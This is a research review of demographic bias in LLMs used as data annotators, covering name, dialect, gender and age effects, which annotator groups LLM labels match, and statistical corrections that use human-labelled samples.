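In Törnberg's audit, minority names helped only on the "hireable" question. Arab names raised the result by 7.6 points, the largest name effect in the audit, and the gap was significant in 12 of the 19 models. Black names raised it in every model, though never significantly, and Asian names raised it in 17. Hispanic names made no difference on average. By contrast, when researchers send matched applications to real employers, minority names usually get fewer replies.

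Like Gaebler and colleagues, Törnberg suspects that post-training overcorrects for bias, but only in its most visible form. When "Lakisha" gets a lower hiring score than "Emily" on the same text, the bias is obvious, so developers have a reason to fix it. Bias triggered by grammar is harder to notice, and the same models lowered "hireable" by 30.5 points for AAVE. An earlier experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, cited by Abdullah and Orji, supports this account. In it, training on human feedback made models more favourable towards Black people when race was stated openly, but left their associations with AAVE intact.

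The pattern across groups fits this explanation less well. A correction for familiar discrimination should help Black applicants most, because the best-known hiring experiment of this kind compared Black and White names. Instead, the models favoured Arab names more than twice as much as Black names, and did not favour Hispanic names. Törnberg did not test the explanation. Someone who tested only names and only hireability would conclude that these models favour minorities.

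### What Törnberg's audit can't settle

The names and the dialect are American, so the results may not hold for a Turkish name in Germany or a regional accent in written French. There are only 35 dialect pairs, and Törnberg made them by applying a list of grammatical features. Real AAVE writing may contain fewer such features per sentence, which would weaken the cue.

Missing answers are another difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable answers to only 69.6% of the name questions, and three Gemini models to between 75% and 80% of the dialect questions. In one passage Törnberg attributes the gaps in the name experiment to safety refusals on negative questions, and in another to formatting failures. The reason for the gaps matters because if a model declines to say whether "Deandre" has been in prison but answers for "Kyle", dropping the pair removes a case where the name changed the model's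 behaviour.

The audit also provides no measure of gender bias. Each pair swapped a man's name for another man's, or a woman's for another woman's.

### Does changing only the gender change the label?

In the closest large test on gender, *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five LLMs assign emergency patients an urgency level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The cases combined age, symptoms, vital signs and medication from a Boston hospital's records with invented first names. Young and Matthews made a second version of 9,346 cases with the gender and first name changed. They also ran both versions with the name, gender and age removed, which should make the two texts identical.

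| Model | Labels that differed | Differed with name, gender and age removed | Less urgent as a woman | Less urgent as a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 21.0% | 22.8% |

The last two columns follow from the flip rates and ratios that Young and Matthews report. They treat any flip rate above 5% as more than chance, and conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender. This is doubtful because, as the third column shows, three of the models gave different labels about as often, or more often, when neither text indicated gender. Most of those three models' flips are therefore probably random. The comparison isn't exact, because removing age may itself have made some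 cases harder to judge.

The direction of the flips is better evidence, because random flips should go both ways equally often. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated 8.2% of patients as less urgent when they were described as women and 3.8% when they were described as men, a net gap of 4.4 points. Without the cues, its flips split evenly. Changing only the gender word still put women at a disadvantage, while swapping a name for another of the same gender shifted ratings in no clear direction. For chest pain, the model rated 91 patients as less urgent when they were described as women and 10 when they were described as men. This is strong evidence that one LLM annotator labels women differently. The net gap was 1.7 points against women for Gemini-3-Flash and 1.8 points against men for Nemotron-3-Super.

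Other tests found no effect of gender, but they were weaker. Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, had 14 LLMs rate how likeable six fictional employees were, then swapped each employee's name and pronouns. The average rating was 4.22 out of 7 before the swap and 4.21 after. However, the original six included both men and women, so if every model had preferred women, some ratings would have risen, others would have fallen, and the average would have stayed the same. Only a second test, with one employee called Alex, could have detected a general preference. Alex scored 5.39 as "he", 5.28 as "she" and 5.32 as "they", and the differences were not significant. Mahmud and colleagues warn against concluding from this result that LLMs are free of gender bias.

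In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) studied written feedback rather than labels. They took 600 school essays, swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she", and had six LLMs comment on both versions. They then turned the comments into embeddings and measured the distance between those for the original and altered essays. To check whether the distances were larger than chance would produce, they shuffled the comments between the two groups 5,000 times. Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback by a small to medium amount in all six models, but the reverse change had no significant effect in most of their tests.

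That asymmetry must come from the essays or the edits, because the distance between two comments is the same whichever essay came first. In one example, students had written about the Seagoing Cowboys, and the swap turned them into "Seagoing Cowgirls". A model may have responded to what looks like a mistake about the topic, in which case the two essays differ in more than gender.

Du and colleagues also kept the essays the same and changed how the prompt described the student, who was John at a boys' school, Emily at a girls' school or Alex at a mixed one. The feedback differed significantly for GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models. Du and colleagues describe the feedback for girls as more personal and more directive. But GPT-4o mini's feedback scored almost the same for boys (28) and girls (27.1) on their measure of language that supports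 a student's independence, and lowest for Alex. These results don't show that an LLM would give the essays different grades.

The wording of the prompt can also affect the result. According to *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), models choose more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt resembles a gender bias test. Tests of an LLM annotator should therefore use the same prompt as the real labelling task, with no added mention of gender or fairness.

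Early work on LLM annotators often changed something other than the name, pronoun or dialect in a post. In *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024) told LLMs to label posts in the role of a female annotator, then in the role of an annotator who was not female. The labels differed for 2% to 6% of posts, depending on the model and dataset, though some of the difference may be random variation. This comparison shows how a role in the prompt affects labels, but not whether a post gets a different label when its author or subject is a woman.

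### Almost nothing on age

The only direct test of age covered here used choices between two texts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs pick the better of two answers to a question, or the better of two stories. They added a line describing one author as old and the other as young, then swapped the descriptions. All six models leaned towards the text whose author was described as old. Claude 3 Haiku chose the first answer 21 percentage points more often when its author was described as old rather than young, and the first story 29 points more often. For Llama 3 70B, the differences were 7 and 15 points.

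These effects are large and favour older people. But each figure comes from only 100 pairs, the models tested are now outdated, and real texts rarely state that their author is old. An LLM may also take "old" to mean experienced. When Marioriyad and colleagues presented one text as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, the models preferred the one dated 2025. A graduation year of 1988 suggests both an experienced person and outdated knowledge, so we can't predict from these results which way it would move a label.

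The same models showed no consistent preference for male or female authors. The differences ranged from 6 points in favour of women to 4 points in favour of men. With 100 pairs, chance alone could produce differences of this size.

Young and Matthews report results by age but never changed a patient's age, so their results are evidence about gender at different ages. They found that Gemini-3-Flash rated women aged 65 and over as less urgent about twice as often as it did men of that age, with no such gap among patients under 45. None of these studies tested whether changing only a realistic sign of the writer's age in an ordinary text, such as a complaint or a forum post, changes the label.

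### Why a small human-labelled sample misses these effects

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) notes that most research on LLM annotators had looked only at accuracy, by comparing their labels with people's. Such a check can miss a name effect simply because the sample is too small. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap $\delta$ at the 5% level, a researcher needs roughly

$$n \approx 7.8\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}$$

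texts per group, or pairs, where $s^2$ measures how much the individual comparisons vary. Suppose a name shifts a label by 3 points, and the LLM disagrees with the human coders on a fifth of texts. Then $s^2$ is about 0.4 for a comparison of the LLM's errors between two groups, and the researcher needs about 3,500 human-labelled texts from each group. In a paired-text test where a tenth of the pairs get different labels, $s^2$ is 0.1. About 870 pairs are enough, and nobody has to label them by hand. Correcting for many comparisons raises both numbers.

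Dialect effects are large enough to detect in a much smaller sample, but only if the researcher tests for them. A random sample may contain very few AAVE texts, and datasets rarely record the writer's dialect, so the researcher has no groups to compare.

Splitting the results by group helps, but the cause can still be unclear. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) reports that an LLM's scores for English test essays were consistently off by an amount linked to the writer's first language. The mismatch might reflect real differences in proficiency or bias in the model.

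A group comparison can also look acceptable when the paired-text test does not. Young and Matthews decided in advance to accept a gap of less than 5 percentage points between the shares of women and men placed in the two most urgent levels. DeepSeek-V3.1's gap was 2.4 points.

Asking the LLM to explain its labels is no substitute for testing whether a detail such as a name changes them. In the experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues, the author's age never appeared in the models' explanations of their choices between two stories. For the factual answers, it appeared in at most 8% of any model's explanations.

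## Whose judgement do LLM labels reproduce when people disagree?

LLM labels usually match the judgements of White annotators better than those of Black annotators. On offensiveness, they probably match younger annotators better than older ones, though the evidence comes mostly from one dataset. The labels don't consistently match either men's or women's judgements better. Tests of names and dialect don't measure whose judgements the labels match, so an LLM annotator could pass them all and still produce labels that follow one group's view of what is offensive, polite or sexist.

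### How one label erases a minority view

Suppose ten people, eight under 50 and two older, judge whether 100 comments are offensive. All ten agree on 90 of the comments and call 20 of those offensive. The eight younger people call the other 10 offensive, but the two older people don't. A majority vote then labels 30 comments offensive, although the older people called only 20 of them offensive.

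Suppose a group of annotators labels 100 comments, and the older fifth of the group disagrees with the majority on ten of them. An LLM annotator that reproduces every majority label scores 100%, but a model trained on its labels gets no examples of the older annotators' view on those ten comments. If the LLM had matched the older annotators' labels on five of the ten, its score would have dropped to 95%. A soft label of 0.8 would record that a fifth of the annotators disagreed, but not that they were the older ones.

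Averages can hide disagreement too. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated on a scale from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The men gave it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups averaged 2.5, but the women disagreed far more among themselves. When the prompt named no group, Llama 70B put the highest probability on 4, which none of the eight people had chosen.

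### How much groups of people differ

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed English and Spanish tweets that six people each had labelled as sexist or not. According to the abstract, the annotators' demographics account for about 8% of the variance in the labels. The results section attributes the 8% to demographics and residual error together, and the published numbers suggest that even this is too generous. The statistical model estimates a variance of 33.72 between tweets, 5.54 between individual annotators and 0.30 between languages. A model of this type also assumes a residual variance of $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29, whatever the data look like. This gives

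$$\frac{33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30}{33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30 + 3.29} = 0.923$$

which is exactly the 92.3% that Mohammadi and colleagues report for everything except the 8%. So the 8% seems to be the assumed residual, and it doesn't measure demographics at all. On the same calculation, the tweets themselves account for about 79% of the variance and individual annotators for about 13%.

Ethnicity, education and region significantly affected how readily people called a tweet sexist, but gender and age did not. Even so, the majority view among women on whether a tweet was sexist matched the majority view among men for only 74% of tweets. Each tweet had six annotators, so each of these majorities rests on a few people, and individual differences could explain much of the mismatch.

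Most of the evidence on offensiveness comes from POPQUORN, a public dataset of ratings by Americans whose gender, age and race are on record. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) analysed 1,000 of its offensiveness ratings, which averaged 1.77 out of 5 for men and 1.58 for women. Ratings differed more by age. For example, annotators under 30 gave a 5 to the comment "Women's studies is dumb though, stop defending your degree?", while most of those aged 50 and over gave it a 1.

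The gender gap is doubtful. In 12,489 ratings from the same dataset, Occhipinti and colleagues found that men's and women's average scores were each within 0.03 points of the overall average on a five-point scale. Black annotators rated the comments about 0.2 points more offensive than average.

### Which groups the labels match

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), Schäfer, Combs and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude rate POPQUORN's comments for offensiveness and its emails for politeness. They then measured how far each LLM rating was from three people's ratings of the same text. The LLMs' ratings were further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators', by about 0.2 points for offensiveness and about 0.15 points for politeness. The annotators' gender made no significant difference on either task.

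Age mattered only for offensiveness, where the distance grew by 0.01 points for each year of an annotator's age. Schäfer and colleagues call all these effects small, but 0.01 points a year adds up to 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old, twice the difference between Black and White annotators. (Because the published figure is rounded, the true total could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6.)

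Two other studies compared several datasets, and neither tested age. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) used five datasets on offensive or hateful language, with about 219,000 human labels. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) used four datasets, three LLMs and three prompts per dataset. It concluded that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern.

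| Study | Models and data | Gender of annotators | Age of annotators | Race of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and colleagues | 2 models, 2 tasks | No significant difference | Further from older people on offensiveness only | Further from Black than White people |
| Alipour and colleagues | 2 models, 5 datasets | Closer to women in four datasets, to men in one | Not tested | Further from Black than White people in all five |
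| Brown and colleagues | 3 models, 4 datasets | Direction varies by dataset | Not tested | Closer to White people in two datasets, to everyone else in one |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | GPT-5.2, 2 tasks | Not the focus | Furthest from people aged 50 and over | Not the focus |
| Occhipinti and colleagues | 23 open models, 3 tasks | Almost no difference | Varies by model and task | Closer to White than Black people |

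### Do these results conflict?

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do, partly because the teams grouped annotators differently. Brown and colleagues put all non-White annotators in one category, while Alipour and colleagues kept the groups separate. On NLPositionality, a dataset both teams used, Alipour and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's labels correlated at 0.66 with those of White annotators, 0.65 with those of Asian annotators and 0.41 with those of Black annotators. Asian annotators supplied almost three times as many labels as Black annotators, so a combined category would largely hide the lower correlation for Black annotators.

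Brown and colleagues also found that disagreement among the annotators predicted an LLM's agreement with them far better than demographics did. The choice of model and prompt mattered too, though less consistently. This is good evidence that demographics explain little of the overall mismatch, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards one group, because an LLM can only favour one group's view on texts where people disagree. Alipour and colleagues also found that the difficulty of the text was important, but the disadvantage for Black annotators grew when they controlled for it.

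The remaining disagreement is about what counts as substantial. On Brown and colleagues' measure, 0.5 means that an LLM leans towards neither group, and all their results fell between 0.46 and 0.55. A lean of that size is a minor problem for a researcher who wants a roughly correct label on each post, but it is more serious in a dataset of a million posts, because a consistent lean doesn't average out.

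The reversals in gender preference between datasets may be due more to the datasets than to the LLMs. LLMs tend to call borderline posts offensive, so they agree more with annotators who happened to receive clearly offensive posts or to be easily offended. If those annotators are mostly women in one dataset and mostly men in another, the apparent gender preference reverses. Alipour and colleagues found support for this explanation, but their controls still left most of the variation unexplained.

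Occhipinti and colleagues compared the spread of ratings in each group with the probabilities that a model gave to the five ratings. They scored the match from 0 to 1:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}}{4}$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one set of ratings into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is four. For instruction-tuned models, the kind people use to label data, the average score was 0.047 higher for White annotators than for Black ones, which is equivalent to moving 19% of the probability by one step. The gender gap was below 0.01.

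Part of the racial gap is an artefact, because a group with fewer raters per text is harder to match. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept only one rating per group for each text, the gap shrank, but every instruction-tuned model still matched White annotators better.

The evidence on age is thinner. When the prompt named no group, GPT-5.2's estimate of average offensiveness was off by 14 percentage points for people aged 18 to 34, 18 for those aged 35 to 49 and 28 for those aged 50 and over. Its errors on politeness were 4, 7 and 11 points. This increase with age agrees with what Schäfer and colleagues found for earlier models. However, judging by the sampling figures that Mehrotra and colleagues report, only about 110 of their 1,000 offensiveness ratings and fewer than 50 of the politeness ratings came from people aged 50 and over. Both teams also used POPQUORN, whose offensiveness ratings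 come from 262 people. Most of the instruction-tuned models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested were closest to the youngest annotators overall, but the closest age group varied by task.

### Telling the LLM to answer as a member of a group

One possible remedy is to name a group in the prompt, for example by telling the LLM that it is a Black woman, and to collect a label for each group. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this by comparing how closely each model's labels matched a group's labels before and after the prompt named that group.

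Across the three tasks, naming the group slightly improved the match for White annotators, men, and people with a college degree or only a high school education. It worsened the match for Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with a graduate degree. No age group showed a clear change. The decline was mostly in the offensiveness task, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black annotators, by 0.035 for both women and Asian annotators, and by 0.087 for Black women. These results are for instruction-tuned models. With base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, naming the group improved the match for every group.

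The ratings suggest why. The table shows how far each group's offensiveness ratings were from the overall average, and how much naming the group shifted instruction-tuned models' ratings. I converted both to points on the five-point scale.

| Group named in the prompt | Actual difference from average | Change in the LLM's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 |
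| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black annotators and produced a false one for women. A researcher who used these labels to study whether women are more easily offended would find a gender gap that isn't in the human ratings.

The harm to Black annotators is better established than the benefit to White annotators and men. When Occhipinti and colleagues rewrote the prompt as an interview in which the annotator states their own identity, the LLM's labels matched those of all sixteen groups less closely, including White people and men.

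A change in the labels also doesn't prove that the LLM has adopted a group's perspective. Schäfer and colleagues gave their models irrelevant personal details, such as a house number and a favourite colour, and these sometimes changed offensiveness ratings more than demographic details did. However, the changes from irrelevant details followed no consistent pattern.

Adding more detail about the person doesn't reliably improve a model's agreement with people. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the recorded attributes on five open models. When agreement improved at all, it usually peaked at one to three attributes and fell when the prompt included all of them. The method partly explains the peak, because eight attributes give 56 combinations of three but only one of eight, and the best of 56 will look good partly by luck. On offensiveness,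 adding age or gender often made agreement significantly worse. On a task about emotions, adding age raised one model's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points, but two other models did worse with every description tested.

Mehrotra and colleagues found no benefit from describing older annotators in the prompt when LLMs rated offensiveness. GPT-5.2's error for people aged 50 and over was 27.9 points with an ordinary prompt and 28.4 with the description. They recommend collecting some human ratings from each group and using them to correct the LLM's averages.

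### Asking about the group instead

LLMs do better when the prompt asks what share of a group would find a text toxic. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Fallback to Frontline*, using 120 comments that at least 50 members of each group had judged. For women, one LLM estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

That is useful when a researcher can afford only a few annotators, but it is a low bar. If half of all women find a comment toxic, the expected squared error from asking four of them is

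$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{4} = 0.0625 = 0.25^2$$

so an LLM whose estimate is 25 percentage points off does just as well.

The method also works less well for smaller groups. On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, errors rose as the group became more specific and were generally larger for less common racial groups. Amin and colleagues also tested whether LLMs could estimate how much the views of men and non-binary people differed on each comment. People did significantly better at this than most of the LLMs.

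## How do wrong and missing labels distort group comparisons?

Researchers often use labels to compare groups without training any model, for example to test whether women receive more hostile replies than men. If an LLM annotator puts some people in the wrong group, the measured difference usually shrinks. If it leaves people unlabelled, the difference can shrink or grow, depending on who is missing. Researchers can correct the measured difference using a random sample of human labels, but any prejudice in those labels remains.

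### How errors shrink a gap

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 80% of A and 30% of B support a policy. An annotator puts 10% of each group in the other one. The people it labels A are then nine-tenths A and one-tenth B, and the reverse is true of those it labels B. The observed rates are

$$0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 30 = 75 \qquad 0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 80 = 35$$

so a 50-point gap becomes 40. More generally, if a share $a$ of the people labelled A really belong to B, and a share $b$ of those labelled B really belong to A, then

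$$\text{observed gap} = (1 - a - b) \times \text{true gap}$$

This assumes that the mislabelled people are typical of their true group. Labelling more people doesn't help, because the new labels mix the groups in the same proportions.

Wrong group labels distort the data for smaller groups more. If A has 900 people and B has 100, a 10% error rate mislabels 90 people from A as B but only 10 from B as A. Half of the people labelled B then actually belong to A, and the observed gap falls to about 24 points, about half the true gap.

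Errors in the label being compared, such as "hostile" or "suitable", also shrink a gap if they are equally common in both groups. If they are more common in one group, they can widen the gap, reverse it or create one where none exists, like the 15-point gap in the invented hiring example.

### A test on 20,000 voters

*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) measured these distortions using a sample of 19,998 voters from North Carolina's voter file, which records self-reported race. Three LLMs and several older tools inferred each voter's race from their name, in some cases with their address. The file also contains party registration and year of birth, so the researchers could compare the true gaps between White and Black voters in these variables with the gaps calculated from each tool's labels.

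In the sample, 20.4% of White voters and 73.3% of Black voters were registered Democrats. White voters were also 4.3 years older on average.

| Source of the race labels | Registration gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|
| Voters' own reports | 52.9 points | 4.3 years |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.5 | 4.8 |
| pyethnicity, a tool trained on voter files | 27.2 | 3.8 |
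| Haiku, with pyethnicity where Haiku gave no label | 26.7 | 4.2 |

Hard labels from every tool understated the registration gap, by 36% (Haiku) to 65% (Qwen). The formula above explains most of the understatement. Gemini labelled 34.8% of Black voters White and 5.1% of White voters Black. So among White and Black voters alone, about 30% of those it labelled White were Black, and about 10% of those it labelled Black were White. The formula predicts that Gemini's labels would show a gap of about 32 points. They showed a gap of 25.8 points, probably in part because Gemini also labelled some Hispanic, Asian and other voters White or Black.

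Soft labels, which record the annotator's uncertainty, can make this problem worse. Pipal and colleagues tested them with the older tools' probabilities, counting a voter with a 60% chance of being Black as six-tenths of a Black voter. This understated the gap by 58% to 81%. When names are ambiguous, the method assigns part of almost every voter to the wrong group.

Only BIRDiE, a statistical model, came close to the true registration gap, with main estimates within 3 points of it. BIRDiE estimates race and party together, so a voter's registration helps to indicate the voter's race. It assumes that name and party are unrelated among people of the same race and area. It also needs race probabilities, which the researchers calculated from US census data on surnames and places. No comparable method has passed such a test for gender or for names outside the United States.

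### When the missing people differ from the rest

Haiku was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, the highest figure of any tool. But it labelled only 50.5% of them, and those were the easier half. On the same voters, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time, and when the researchers kept only the half of its labels that it was most confident in, it was right 94.1% of the time. (These figures leave out the 2,000 voters who reported some other race.)

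The missing labels were unevenly spread. Haiku gave no usable label to 75% of Black voters, 67.5% of White voters, 29.4% of Asian voters and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. Someone who counted its labels would conclude that 9.7% of the sample was Black, when the true share was 25%.

Missing labels also explain most of the error in Haiku's age gap. Let $\Delta$ be the true gap, $\hat{\Delta}$ the gap according to the tool's labels, and $\Delta_S$ the true gap among only those voters that the tool labelled. Then

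$$\hat{\Delta} - \Delta = \underbrace{(\hat{\Delta} - \Delta_S)}_{\text{misclassification}} + \underbrace{(\Delta_S - \Delta)}_{\text{selection}}$$

Haiku's labels gave a gap of 10.3 years ($\hat{\Delta}$), which overstated the true gap of 4.3 years ($\Delta$) by 6.0 years. With $\Delta_S$ at 8.7 years, wrong labels accounted for 1.6 years of the error ($\hat{\Delta} - \Delta_S$) and missing labels for 4.4 ($\Delta_S - \Delta$).

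Nearly all of the selection came from the answer "Unknown", which the prompt allowed. Black voters who got this answer were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters. Those whom Haiku explicitly refused to classify averaged 47.5, which offset part of the effect. Unlabelled Black voters were therefore only 1.4 years older on average than all Black voters, but they made up three-quarters of the group. The labelled quarter must have averaged about 46, roughly four years younger than Black voters as a whole.

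Haiku wasn't asked about age, and the result doesn't show that it treats older people worse. Pipal and colleagues suggest that distinctive first names may be more common among younger people, which would make younger Black voters easier to identify, but they couldn't test this.

The researchers filled in Haiku's missing labels with labels from pyethnicity. This almost eliminated the error in the estimated age gap, but the estimate of the registration gap fell from 33.8 points to 26.7, further from the truth. The added labels put everyone back in the comparison but also introduced pyethnicity's mistakes. The best way to handle missing labels therefore depends on which gap a researcher wants to measure.

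Changing the prompt involves a similar trade-off. In a trial with 200 voters, Haiku labelled 50% of them and was right about 80% of those. When told the work was academic research, it labelled 82% but was right about only 61% of those, giving roughly 20 more correct labels and 44 more wrong ones. When asked about "ethnic or cultural background", it labelled just 1% of names.

How often Haiku labelled people's gender from their names depended on where the names came from. It labelled 95.7% of a sample of 300 political scientists, most of them Western, and 97% of the labels that could be checked were correct. It labelled only 8.2% of 10,000 Chinese given names written in the Latin alphabet, many of which both men and women use. Pipal and colleagues didn't measure how this would affect a comparison of women and men, but a study using these labels would leave out most people with Chinese names.

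Many bias tests can't detect uneven refusals because they discard refusals before scoring the answers. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused more often for some nationalities than for others. This result is hard to interpret, though, because the model may have refused prompts about North Koreans because of sanctions.

### How the choice of model changes a study's conclusion

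The voter study shows how far labels can move two particular gaps, while Baumann and colleagues examined how often LLM labels would change a study's conclusion. They ran 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets through 18 LLMs, with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two sets of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, or texts by men and by women. They ran each test with human labels and with LLM labels, and counted the LLM result as wrong if it differed from the human-label result in statistical significance or direction.

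| Labels from | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random guessing | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The first column covers hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover those where they did. The overall risk weights both kinds equally. By this measure, the smallest Llama model was hardly better than labelling at random.

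More accurate labels reduced the risk but didn't remove it. One model judged whether tweets were relevant to a topic with 96% accuracy, yet its labels still led to the wrong conclusion 16% of the time. The wording of the prompt made little difference on average, but a researcher who tries many combinations of model and prompt could choose one that gives the result they want. When there was no real difference, at least one combination produced a false one for 94.4% of hypotheses. When there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

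These figures probably make honest research look less reliable than it is. A result with a p-value of 0.04 from human labels and 0.06 from LLM labels counts as a wrong conclusion, even if the two estimates are almost the same. A second team of human coders would presumably change some conclusions too, since Nakamura and colleagues found that recent LLMs agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. But the 5% threshold doesn't explain all of the error, because even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

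The 31% also covers all kinds of comparisons, so it doesn't measure age or gender bias. The models are outdated, but better ones may not remove the problem. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that LLMs with similar benchmark scores can disagree enough to affect scientific conclusions.

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts before the analysis and report every combination they try. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to a model that hasn't been released yet, so nobody can test prompts on it first.

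### Correcting the statistics with human labels

Researchers can remove the LLM's bias from a statistic if people label a random sample of the same texts. Without this step, high accuracy isn't enough. In a simulation from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), the automatic labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only 40% of the time.

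The simplest correction replaces the LLM's label for text $i$ with

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{Y}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i\right)$$

where $\hat{Y}_i$ is the LLM's label, $Y_i$ is the human label, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the text is in the human-labelled sample. $R_i$ is 1 if the text is in the sample and 0 if it isn't, so texts outside the sample keep the LLM's label. Over many possible samples, $R_i$ averages $\pi_i$, which gives

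$$E[\tilde{Y}_i] = \hat{Y}_i + \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i}\left(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i\right) = Y_i$$

The LLM's label cancels out, so its bias does too, however large. The researcher must know every text's chance of selection, which can't be zero for any text.

In the hiring example, the LLM annotator called 72 of the 200 older applicants suitable, while the recruiters would have called 100 suitable. Suppose the recruiters check a random half of all applications, so each correction counts double. Among older applicants, they would find on average 15 suitable people whom the LLM had rejected and 1 unsuitable person whom it had accepted. The corrected count is 72 + 30 − 2 = 100. The same calculation for the 800 younger applicants gives 408 + 16 − 24 = 400. Both groups are now at 50%, which removes the 15-point gap.

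Estimates from any single sample will differ from these averages. If the recruiters checked only 20 older applicants, the corrected rate for that group would have a standard error of about 8 points. The standard error would be about 11 points with the 20 human labels alone, so the LLM's labels make the estimate modestly more precise.

Corrections based on a human-labelled sample can also make estimates less precise. They depend on the differences between human and LLM labels, and if those differences vary more than the human labels themselves, using the LLM only adds noise. For a category that applies to 10% of texts, this happens once the LLM mislabels more than roughly 9% of all texts. More elaborate corrections, including the one by Egami and colleagues, avoid much of the problem by using the sample to estimate how well the LLM's labels predict the human ones.

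In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) compared the versions using GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on three social science datasets. With hard labels, the simple correction was less precise than human labels alone on both hate speech and protest events with all three models. The learned version with soft labels was more precise than human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For Claude Sonnet 5, the improvement was equivalent to adding about 25% more human labels on hate speech and 60% more on protest events.

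Baumann and colleagues found correction less useful than Wang and Li did. It reduced false differences to about the level of human labels alone, but it missed many more real differences than uncorrected labels did. On average, 1,000 human labels with no LLM led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used one. The two studies used different models, and Wang and Li measured the size of the error while Baumann and colleagues looked at whether a result was significant. In both, correction let researchers learn more from the same human labels, but a few dozen of them still couldn't replace a large sample.

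The correction can also handle missing labels. Because the LLM's label cancels out, the researcher can enter any placeholder where the LLM refused to answer, as long as those texts can also be chosen for the human sample. Dropping those texts before the correction would leave the selection bias in place.

If the LLM's labels say which group a person belongs to, as in the voter study, the sample has to include each person's true group. A human coder often can't tell a writer's age or race from a text, so researchers may have to ask people directly. The statistics also become more complicated, because the error is in the variable that defines the groups. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), the R package dsl can handle errors in this variable as well as in the outcome.

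### What the correction can't repair

The correction moves the statistics towards the human labels, whether or not those labels are right. If the recruiters mark down older applicants, the corrected gap will include their prejudice and could be less accurate than the gap in the LLM's own labels. The correction also doesn't determine whose judgement should count when groups of annotators disagree.

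Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, offer a partial remedy. Ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert then labels a random part of it, in which items the coders disagreed on are more likely to be included. The researcher applies the correction twice, first to bring the coders' labels into line with the expert's and then to bring the LLM's into line with the result. This removes the coders' bias but not the expert's. In tests on artificial and partly artificial data, the error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone, as long as the coders' labels were informative.

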